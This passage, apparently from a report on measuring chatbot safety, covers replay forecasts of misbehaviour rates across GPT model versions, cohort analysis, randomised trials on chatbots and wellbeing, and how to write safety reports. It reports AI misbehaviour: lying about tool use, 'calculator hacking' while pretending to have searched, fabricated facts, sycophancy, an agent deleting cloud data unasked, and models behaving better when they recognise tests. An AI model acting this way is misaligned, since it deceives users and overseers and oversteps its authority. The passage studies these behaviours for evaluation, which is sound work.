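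Three of the hard-prompt tests' six errors concerned extremism. The tests had found no extremism failures in either the old or the new model, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard-prompt tests in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the hard-prompt tests 9 times. Replay's advantage is therefore real but rests on few cases, and nearly half of it comes from an extremism test that was too easy to register any change.

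Overall, replay was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ on the test of whether it was better). These are some of the results, per 100,000 responses.

| | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
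| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, while assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same would have missed it. But replay also predicted a fall in emotional reliance, which instead more than doubled. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Assuming GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

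The scoring rule gives more weight to common misbehaviour, so the overall result depends on a few rows of this table. Replay's gain on lies about tools almost exactly cancels its loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining difference comes from calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues put more emphasis on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of them. Large changes do matter most when deciding whether to release a model, but this comparison favours replay because it includes only categories where the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that much. Replay won in only 3 of the other 9 categories, and an operator can't know before release which group a category will fall into.

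A sensible operator would therefore use both forecasts, and investigate when replay predicts a rate far from last period's. If the two agree, that is only mildly reassuring, as the case of emotional reliance shows.

### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions of the live product. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 separates the two. If $r(5.4)$ is the rate observed in the live product, then

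$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed inputs}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay conditions}} .$$

In the first fraction, the same model answers two sets of conversations under the same replay conditions. In the second, the model and the conversations are the same, so any gap beyond chance must come from the replay.

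Changed inputs alone caused errors of up to about 2.5-fold. The largest errors came mainly from the replay conditions. For calculator hacking, the total error was 21-fold, so the replay conditions must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Errors from the two sources can also cancel, which makes some forecasts look more reliable than they are.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because an operator can fix its own software but can't stop its users from changing. However, the 2.5 figure comes from one pair of consecutive versions of the same chatbot, and the conversations used for the forecast ended only about six weeks before the test period began. Changed inputs could cause much larger errors for a product that adds a major feature or opens in many new countries.

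An operator can run the same check before any launch by replaying the current model's conversations through the current model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and reported in the system card that the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6 Sol's replay with GPT-5.5's replay, rather than with GPT-5.5's live rate, so that errors common to both replays would cancel.

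It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, though, because the replay software had changed too much since. An operator that wants to check its forecasts should keep the old replay software running until it has graded the new model's live conversations.

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. The operator also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to see whether it deletes anything. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past results of similar commands and read-only access to online services.

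They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real and a simulated ending and tried to pick the real one. With all this help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without it (guessing would give 50%). The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so the result may overstate how realistic the simulator is. In the later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

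The forecast from that later test was reasonably accurate. In replay, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a replay of more than 54,000 internal tasks. Both results concern OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ a great deal from customers' work.

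### Variation within a single deployment

Many safety reports compare the average rate under one model with the average under the next. Williams and colleagues found that for the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between consecutive deployments. The difference between deployments was bigger only for the categories with the largest variation. A modest change after a launch is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused it.

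Users may not have caused all the variation within a deployment, because OpenAI also updated the *system prompt* (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) and made other adjustments during that time. A new instruction about medical advice could change the model's behaviour overnight under the same model name. The weekly figures can't separate such an update from a change in what users asked.

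Chance may also play a part. The study covered about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, an average week would contain one or two cases, so the weekly rate could double or fall to zero by chance.

An operator can separate these causes by recording which system prompt each conversation used, then replaying one set of conversations under both the old and the new prompt. It should use recent conversations where possible. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get a broad range of uses, and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

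### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders have no access to a company's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Researchers at OpenAI tested this by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They compared the resulting forecasts with the rates in the live product. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

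That is a decent result for conversations two to three years old, but some errors were much larger than the average. In a related analysis with five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. The WildChat conversations include very few long tasks with many tools. About two-thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

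OpenAI's own staff ran this study with OpenAI's graders and checked it against private data, so it was not an independent replication. Outsiders could replay conversations but couldn't check the results against that data. They usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for misbehaviour such as deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

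Public conversations may be more useful for comparing companies than for forecasting rates because, like a standard population, they give every model the same mix of requests. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Petri, an automated safety test made by Anthropic, had also ranked some of these models, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs they shared. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour other OpenAI models, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may partly reflect general quality instead of serious risks. A developer could also train its model on a public set, which would improve its score without making it safer elsewhere.

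### Replay and fixed test sets

Most published safety scores come from fixed sets of test questions, which also hold the mix constant and can concentrate on dangers that are rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including one. Operators therefore still need tests designed to find such failures.

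But fixed questions do not guarantee a stable measurement. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on the same 2,617 test cases in four set-ups, producing 62,808 results. In one set-up the model answered directly. The others added a *scaffold*, software that organises the model's work, for example by having it reason in steps or adding a second copy of the model as a critic.

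Two of the scaffolds changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into parts and combines the results. It lowered the share from 72.8% to 65.5%, which looks like a serious loss of safety.

Most of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up the task. Keeping the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes described earlier, the share of safe answers rose from 83.0% to 99.2% when the models answered in their own words. On the ambiguous questions, they could then write that the passage didn't contain enough information. Across three safety benchmarks, changing the format moved scores by about 6 to 20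 points.

A developer that switched from multiple-choice to open-ended questions between two reports could therefore announce a large improvement without changing its model. Gringras also found that the effect of a scaffold depended on the model. The map-reduce scaffold made one model 16.8 points worse at resisting pressure to agree with the user, and another 18.8 points better. A test of the bare model may therefore be weak evidence of how the agent that customers use will behave.

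The study's single author built the tests mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, but the main conclusions held when he left that model out. His warning against combining benchmarks into one safety score is reasonable but less certain. He estimated the reliability of such a score at zero, but the confidence interval reached 0.75.

Replay avoids the artificial format because it uses real requests and open-ended answers. It is also harder for a model to recognise as a test, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. But replay, like fixed tests, needs a faithful copy of the scaffold. Without one, estimates can be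 far off, as the 21-fold miss shows.

### What replay misses

Old conversations can't contain requests that people make only once a new model or tool exists. If a chatbot gains the ability to make payments in July, nobody will have asked it to pay a bill in June. Replaying the June conversations may therefore show no harmful payments, which the operator should treat as missing evidence, not as a rate of zero. The operator can fill part of the gap with invented requests or a small early release, and replay the first real conversations as soon as they arrive.

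Replay also stops after one response, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. Suppose the old model urged a user to see a doctor, and she replied that she had booked an appointment. The new model then continues a conversation that has already gone well. If it had handled the conversation from the start, it might have told her not to worry, and she might never have booked. The old model's good replies can therefore make the new model look safer than it is, and bad replies can make it look less safe.

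Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring about average rates, but a test of single responses could still miss slow changes such as growing dependence. OpenAI separately tests long conversations about mental health and self-harm, using simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. In the self-harm conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable responses 85.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 97.7% for the older GPT-5.4. Like OpenAI's other hard-case tests, these don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong, and simulated users may react differently from real ones.

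Finally, no user reads a replayed response, so a grader can judge whether a reply about medication is dangerous but can't tell whether the user would have taken the tablets, asked a pharmacist or closed the app. Two models with the same rate of bad replies could do different amounts of harm if people trust one of them more. To measure that harm, an operator has to follow real users after the conversation ends.

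## Follow the same users over time and run experiments

To see what happens to users over months, an operator can first group them by when they joined and track each group, or *cohort*, separately. The table gives the number of users per 10,000 who come to harm each quarter at an invented service.

| Cohort | Users | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, joined in the first quarter | 10 million | 4 | 5 | 6 |
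| B, joined in the second quarter | 30 million | | 2 | 3 |
| C, joined in the third quarter | 60 million | | | 1 |
| All users | | 4 | 2.75 | 2.1 |

The aggregate rate falls by almost half because large groups of low-risk users join, but the rate rises in both cohorts that the operator could follow for more than one quarter. The number of people harmed grows from 4,000 in the first quarter to 21,000 in the third.

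Growth can mask this only temporarily. If nobody joined in the fourth quarter and each cohort's rate rose by another 1 per 10,000, the aggregate would jump from 2.1 to 3.1. Critics might blame whatever the operator released that quarter, even though the risk to existing users had been rising at the same pace for months.

### Length of use, calendar date and joining date

The table can't show why the rates rose. People may come to more harm the longer they use the product, perhaps because they grow dependent on it. Or each update may have made the product riskier for everyone, while people in the later cohorts were at lower risk to begin with.

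More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the calendar date $D$ always equals the joining date $J$ plus the length of use $L$. Suppose each quarter of use adds $a$ to the rate, each calendar quarter adds $b$ and each quarter's delay in joining adds $c$. Then for any number $k$,

$$aL + bD + cJ = (a+k)L + (b-k)D + (c+k)J ,$$

since $L - D + J = 0$. An analyst can therefore attribute a steady trend to updates or to length of use without changing a single predicted rate. Demographers call this the age–period–cohort problem.

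Sudden changes are easier to explain than steady trends. If the rate jumps in every cohort in the week of a new release, length of use is probably not the cause, because the cohorts have used the product for different lengths of time. To explain a steady trend, the operator needs other evidence, such as replay or a randomised experiment.

### Correcting a cohort for dropout

In the table, nobody leaves. Suppose instead that cohort A began with 2 million heavy users, with a rate of 12 per 10,000, and 8 million light users, with a rate of 2, for an average of 4. If 5 million light users lose interest and leave over the next two quarters, the cohort's rate rises to 6, as in the table, although nobody's risk has changed. Dropout can also lower a cohort's rate, as when harmed users left in the earlier example.

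*Inverse probability weighting* can correct for the loss of light users. It weights each remaining user by one divided by the probability that similar users stayed. Three in eight light users stayed, so each of them counts as 8/3 people, while each heavy user counts as one. The 3 million remaining light users again represent 8 million, and the weighted rate is 4.

The weights work only if the operator recorded what distinguishes the people who left, and if those people fared no differently from similar people who stayed. The second condition fails when people leave because of a crisis, and weighting can't correct for crises the operator never observed. The operator has to follow these people outside the product, through surveys or, with their consent, health records.

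Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbot characters. About a year later they reached 439 of them again, including 108 who had stopped using the service. People who had used the service more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, so a study of active accounts would have over-represented them.

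Users who stayed more engaged had slightly lower wellbeing, and spending less time with people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. But the second survey measured engagement, wellbeing and in-person contact at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not take part in the follow-up. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who replied, but that model rests on assumptions.

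### Ways to randomise

Random assignment deals with many of these problems. If the operator randomly chooses which users get a new model or safeguard, the two groups will on average have the same mix of people and joining dates, and both will experience the same holidays and news. The operator should assign people instead of single conversations, because harms such as dependence build up over many conversations. It should also follow everyone it assigned, including those who leave.

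A *lasting control group* is a small random share of each new cohort that stays on the old version for months. Suppose cohort A's rate rose from 4 to 6 with the updates, but from 4 to 5.5 in its control group. The updates would then account for only 0.5 of the rise, and the operator would have to look to length of use or outside events to explain the rest. The comparison gets harder to maintain over time, because the operator still has to fix serious faults in the old version.

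A staggered rollout gives misleading results if the comparison group already has the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard makes the harm rate 1 per 10,000 lower in its first month than it would have been without the safeguard, and 3 per 10,000 lower in its second. One group gets it in March and another in April. Between March and April, the rate falls by 2 in the first group and by 1 in the second. An analyst who used the first group as the comparison would conclude that the safeguard had raised the second group's rate by 1.

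These designs compare versions of a product. To measure the effect of using a chatbot at all, researchers can assign some people to start using one or pay existing users to stop.

### Randomised trials of chatbots and wellbeing

Researchers have run several large trials since 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint OpenAI and MIT trial that assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to discuss different kinds of topic. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had each participant hold one conversation, about either a personal problem or hobbies. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activations to make it behave more like a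 friend or more like a formal assistant.

Two trials looked at people's social lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a *sycophantic* chatbot, which affirmed users' views, with a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a time.

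| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Engaging voice against text | Lower emotional dependence (coefficient −0.11) and loneliness (−0.03), with time spent held fixed |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice against hobbies | Wellbeing score 0.09 lower straight afterwards, no clear difference at follow-up (−0.02) |
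| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Friend-like against formal | Sadness when conversations ended 6 points higher out of 100, no change in emotional health (0.00 SD) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Sycophantic against neutral | Satisfaction with social interactions 0.20 SD lower, no clear change in time spent with others |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days | 14 days without AI against 1 day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower, and 0.16 SD lower two weeks later |

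Standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.10 SD is small and would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The result for emotional health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 SD. It comes from British adults in general who had short conversations over four weeks, so it is weak evidence about heavy users or people in crisis.

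The OpenAI–MIT trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it than those who used it less. The trial did not randomise how long people used it, so this is only a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

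The apparent advantage of voice is also doubtful. It comes from an analysis that held daily use fixed, but the engaging voice increased daily use from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16. If longer use makes people more dependent, the adjustment removes part of the harm caused by the voice from the estimate, as adjusting for distress did in the earlier example.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to a comparison with non-use. It used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. One group gave up AI for two weeks and the control group for one day, a design meant to make the groups' expectations and dropout more alike. People in the two-week group saw others in person more often (0.18 SD), and some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not clearly change.

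The effect on loneliness is promising but fragile. Its $p$-value was 0.028, which would have risen above the usual limit of 0.05 if corrected for the trial's three primary outcomes. In addition, 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Payments may explain the difference, since people could earn a bonus of $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. The researchers got similar results when they weighted for dropout. By a rough calculation, the effect would disappear if the extra dropouts in the one-day group had ended up about 0.7 SD less lonely than those who stayed.

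All the participants had also said they would give up AI for $40 a week. People who rely on it heavily might have refused and might have responded differently.

### Choosing what to compare with

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin (2026) argues that the answer depends on what people would otherwise have done. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the other two. The chatbot would therefore appear to reduce loneliness when compared with YouTube, but not when compared with a stranger.

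A longer trial was less favourable to the chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The reduction was around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

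The control group can affect the result even when it receives nothing. In a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment, patients' symptoms improved compared with those of people on a waiting list. Tappin notes that being on a waiting list may itself worsen symptoms, which would exaggerate the benefit. But therapists are scarce, so a long wait may be the realistic alternative for some patients.

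Purpose-built products can also have different effects from general chatbots. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, people who used the wellbeing app Flourish scored 0.33 SD higher on positive emotions after six weeks than the control group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. Word games are a useful control because any daily routine might affect people.

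Trials also often assign activities that people normally choose. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial analysed in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people assigned personal topics and 9.6% among people who picked their own. The effect of assigned conversations is therefore averaged over many people who wouldn't have sought emotional support from a chatbot. The paper argues that such support is better only for those who choose it.

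An operator deciding whether to keep a safeguard should compare the product with and without it. A regulator asking whether chatbots harm the public needs to know what people would do without them, which may be talking to a friend for one person and spending a sleepless night alone for another. Tappin observes that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulation that leads people to harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but doesn't appear to specify what the manipulation should be compared with.

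Widespread use can also change the alternatives to AI. If most people take their questions to chatbots, someone who gives up AI for two weeks may find that friends are less used to being asked. A trial that assigns individuals can't measure this, so researchers would have to assign whole groups, such as schools or workplaces, and compare them.

### What an average effect leaves open

Even a perfect trial measures only the difference between groups. Suppose 10% of people come to harm without a safeguard and 8% with it. The safeguard might protect 2% of people and harm no one, or it might protect all 10% and harm a different 8%. The trial result would be the same in both cases.

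| | Harmed either way | Harmed only without the safeguard | Harmed only with the safeguard | Unharmed either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard harms nobody | 8% | 2% | 0% | 90% |
| Safeguard harms as many as possible | 0% | 10% | 8% | 82% |

In both rows, the first two columns add up to the 10% harmed without the safeguard, and the first and third add up to the 8% harmed with it. If $p_0$ is the rate without the safeguard and $p_1$ the rate with it, the share of people whom the safeguard harms, $q$, must satisfy

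$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0) .$$

Here $q$ can be anywhere from 0 to 8%. A larger trial would measure $p_0$ and $p_1$ more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow this range, because each person's outcome in the other arm would still be unknown.

The upper extreme is implausible for most safeguards, but a smaller amount of harm is plausible. A chatbot that responds to any mention of suicide with a helpline number may save one person and drive away another who wanted to talk.

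The same limit applies to published results. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of people in every group moved from below to above the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, whether they had discussed their problems or their hobbies. They present this as a test of individual harm, but equal rates could mean that the conversations harmed nobody or that they harmed as many people as they helped. If the rate was 7% in both groups, the conversations could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 7% of people.

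Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of dependency, which they defined as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used the friend-like version instead of the formal one. This "number needed to harm" is a net figure. It corresponds to roughly 25% of users with the friend-like version and 21% with the formal one, so the friend-like version could have caused the pattern in anywhere from 4% to 25% of people, while preventing it in up to 21%.

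Dividing users into groups can reveal harm that the average hides. Suppose half of the users are high-risk, and the safeguard lowers their rate from 20% to 15% but raises the rate among the other half from 0 to 1%. The overall rate still falls from 10% to 8%, but the safeguard must have harmed at least 0.5% of all users.

Such a split raises the minimum but rarely lowers the maximum. Under the formula, the maximum falls only if the rates with and without the safeguard add up to more than 100% in some group, which won't happen with a rare harm. To lower the maximum, the operator needs evidence about how the safeguard works, such as interviews with people who closed the chatbot after seeing the helpline number.

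For harms that come and go, researchers can also switch each person repeatedly between the two versions. Any lasting effect would distort that comparison, and Zhao and colleagues' loneliness result suggests that effects can last at least two weeks after the change.

### Subgroups and rare outcomes

Trials large enough to measure an average effect are often too small to compare effects between groups of users. When two groups each make up half the sample, the difference between their effects has twice the margin of error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people.

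Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophantic AI affected people differently according to their social ties, agreeableness or trust in AI. But with about 340 people in each of the four arms, the margin of error for the difference in effect between two halves of the sample would be about 0.3 SD, which is larger than the average effects they reported. The trial could therefore have missed a much stronger reaction among vulnerable people.

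Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer. They suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. But everyone took part within about two months of each other, so the people with the oldest accounts were also the earliest adopters, who may differ from later adopters in other ways. The trial could not rule this out because it randomised who gave up AI, but not when they had opened their accounts.

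Studying rare harms requires far larger trials. If 1 in 10,000 people attempted suicide each month, there would be an average of 0.2 attempts in a one-month trial of 2,000 people. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect a doubling of that rate, and about 470,000 in each group to detect a halving. In practice, only operators and health services can run trials of that size.

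Smaller trials can use a more common warning sign, such as the share of conversations that mention suicidal plans. But the safeguard may change the sign without changing the harm. If people learn that mentioning suicide brings up a helpline message, they may stop mentioning it, and the safeguard will seem to have worked. The operator should therefore check what happened afterwards to at least a sample of people.

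### Consent and withholding protection

Participants in academic trials know that they are taking part. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that an ethics board approved the OpenAI–MIT trial and that participants gave explicit consent and received $100. Companies often test changes on users who have accepted only general terms of service. That may be acceptable when the change is to a menu's layout, but an experiment that could affect someone in crisis should require explicit consent. If asking for consent would spoil the test, an independent ethics board should decide whether the experiment can go ahead and how the operator will inform people afterwards.

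Precautions that protect participants also limit what researchers can learn from a trial. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to remove potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The filter was the right choice, but because of it the trial can't show how such replies affect people.

An operator can estimate in advance how much harm withholding a safeguard would cause. Suppose the safeguard would halve a monthly risk of serious harm of 1 in 10,000. In a one-month trial with 470,000 people in each group, about 24 people in the control group would suffer serious harm that the safeguard would have prevented. Medical researchers accept such harm only when experts are uncertain whether the treatment works, a condition called *equipoise*. The same uncertainty can justify testing a safeguard, because an untested one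 might harm far more people once everyone has it.

An operator can reduce the risk to users by comparing two versions of a safeguard, so that nobody goes without protection, and by keeping existing crisis help in place for both groups. An independent panel can review the results on dates fixed in advance and stop the trial as soon as the answer is clear. Long-term control groups need the same rule, so that people who joined without the safeguard receive it once the evidence shows that it works.

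## Write the safety report

Few readers of a safety report will see transcripts or trial results, so the operator has to publish enough figures for them to tell a change in the mix of users and uses from a change in risk. This takes little extra work if the operator has kept good records.

### A procedure and a completed example

1. Before the period starts, publish the unit of exposure, the definition of harm, the strata and the fixed mix.
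2. Count the exposure in each stratum, across every product that people use for the same purposes.
3. Estimate the number of harmful cases from a random sample that people have checked by hand.
4. Give the aggregate rate, the mix and the rate in each stratum.
5. Recalculate the aggregate rate on the fixed mix, and split its change into a mix effect and a rate effect.
6. Give a margin of error for every estimate.
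7. State which users and conversations the figures leave out.
8. List each change in the model, classifier, routing or definitions, with its date.

An operator that has a matched benchmark, like the ones for car crashes, should add it.

Suppose staff at the invented chatbot's company read separate random samples of 100,000 technical and 200,000 personal conversations from each month. In January, they find 10 harmful technical conversations and 400 harmful personal ones. In July, they find 15 and 520. The rates below are per 10,000 conversations, with 95% margins of error.

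| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million | +200 million |
| Harmful conversations | 86,000 ± 9,000 | 167,500 ± 22,000 | +81,500 ± 24,000 |
| Aggregate rate | 8.6 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.7 | −3.0 ± 1.1 |
| Personal share of conversations | 40% | 17% | −23 points |
| Technical rate | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 1.5 ± 0.8 | +0.5 ± 1.0 |
| Personal rate | 20.0 ± 2.0 | 26.0 ± 2.2 | +6.0 ± 3.0 |
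| Rate on January's mix | 8.6 ± 0.9 | 11.3 ± 1.0 | +2.7 ± 1.3 |
| Mix effect | | | −5.1 ± 0.4 |
| Rate effect | | | +2.1 ± 1.1 |

The rise in the personal rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in the technical rate could easily be. So the operator can't claim that risk rose in both groups, even though it did in the invented data.

These margins also take a lot of staff time. At a minute per conversation, each month's sample takes 5,000 hours to read. If staff had read only 30,000 conversations of each kind per month, the change in the personal rate would have been 6.0 ± 7.7, and the report couldn't have shown a rise. Staff could get similar margins from fewer conversations by sampling those with high classifier scores more often and giving each of them less weight in the estimate.

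The last two steps need words more than numbers.

| | Entry for July |
|---|---|
| Exclusions | Business accounts, and the 2% of conversations that users deleted before staff drew the sample |
| Model | New model for all users from 14 April |
| Classifier | Same topic classifier as in January |
| Routing | Crisis conversations go to the reasoning model from 2 June, and the figures cover both models |
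| Definitions | No change |

A reader can test how much an exclusion matters. If January's figure is right, the deleted July conversations would need a harm rate of about 156 per 10,000, six times the rate for personal conversations, to cancel the fall in the aggregate rate. A rate that high seems unlikely, though people may well delete the conversations that upset them.

An accurate headline for this report would be "Personal conversations become riskier as growth in coding lowers the overall rate". "Rate of harmful conversations falls 35% in six months" would be true but misleading. "Harmful conversations nearly double" would mislead in the other direction, because the total number of conversations tripled.

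### Brevity, secrecy and privacy

If operators worry that nobody will read nine rows of figures, they can limit the summary to the number of harmful conversations, the rate on the fixed mix and the rate in the riskiest stratum, and put the rest in a table. But they should choose the summary figures before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick the ones that look best.

An operator that keeps its traffic volume secret can still publish everything in the first table except the top two rows, because the aggregate rate, the standardised rate and the decomposition need only the stratum rates and each stratum's share of the traffic. It could also publish the number of harmful conversations as an index, with January at 100 and July at 195, but a competitor could combine that with the aggregate rates and work out that traffic had tripled. Companies that already announce their user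 numbers lose little by revealing this growth.

Privacy is a better objection, because a count of two suicidal users in a small language community might identify them. Statistical agencies usually hide counts below some threshold, such as ten. Readers can sometimes recover a single hidden count by subtraction. If a report lists 40, 25 and 12 cases for three languages and a total of 80, the hidden fourth count is 3. The operator can hide a second count, merge small groups or report them once a year instead of every six months. An outside auditor should still see the full table, since a safeguard may be failing one of the small groups.

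### Fixed weights in the Employment Cost Index

Since 1976, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published the Employment Cost Index (ECI), which tracks what employers pay for an hour of labour, including benefits. Lettau, Loewenstein and Cushner (1997) explain that the ECI is a *Laspeyres index*, which keeps the weights of an earlier period and so controls for changes in the mix of industries and occupations.

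The bureau divides jobs into cells, each of which is a broad occupation within an industry. In simplified notation, the formula used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics is

$$\text{ECI}_t = 100\times\frac{\sum_i W_i\,c_i\,(m_{i1}\,m_{i2}\cdots m_{it})}{\sum_i W_i\,c_i},$$

where $W_i$ is the number of people employed in cell $i$ in the base period and $c_i$ is the average cost of their labour then. Each $m_{is}$ is the cost in quarter $s$ divided by the cost in the quarter before, for the same sampled jobs. For the chatbot, $W_i$ would be January's conversations and $c_i$ January's stratum rates. July's index would be $100 \times 11.3/8.6$, or 131.

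Fixed weights can come to differ significantly from the current economy, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reweighting and Recoding in the ECI* acknowledges. It lists six sets of weights since 1976. The bureau used the 2012 weights until September 2022, and when it replaced them, it published the old and new employment distributions side by side. In 2013, the bureau had changed its occupation and industry codes together with the weights, and Branch and Zook's *Introducing 2012 fixed employment weights for the Employment Cost Index* reports minimal impact on the continuity of the series.

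A yearly update seems more sensible than waiting nine years, which would be far too long for a chatbot whose mix changed so much in six months. The operator would announce the date in advance so that it can't choose a flattering moment.

The bureau also publishes average labour costs at each point in time. Schwenk, one of its economists, noted in the 1990s that the ECI had recently risen much faster than those averages. An operator should likewise publish both an index and the ordinary aggregate rate.

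### Revising and chaining the series

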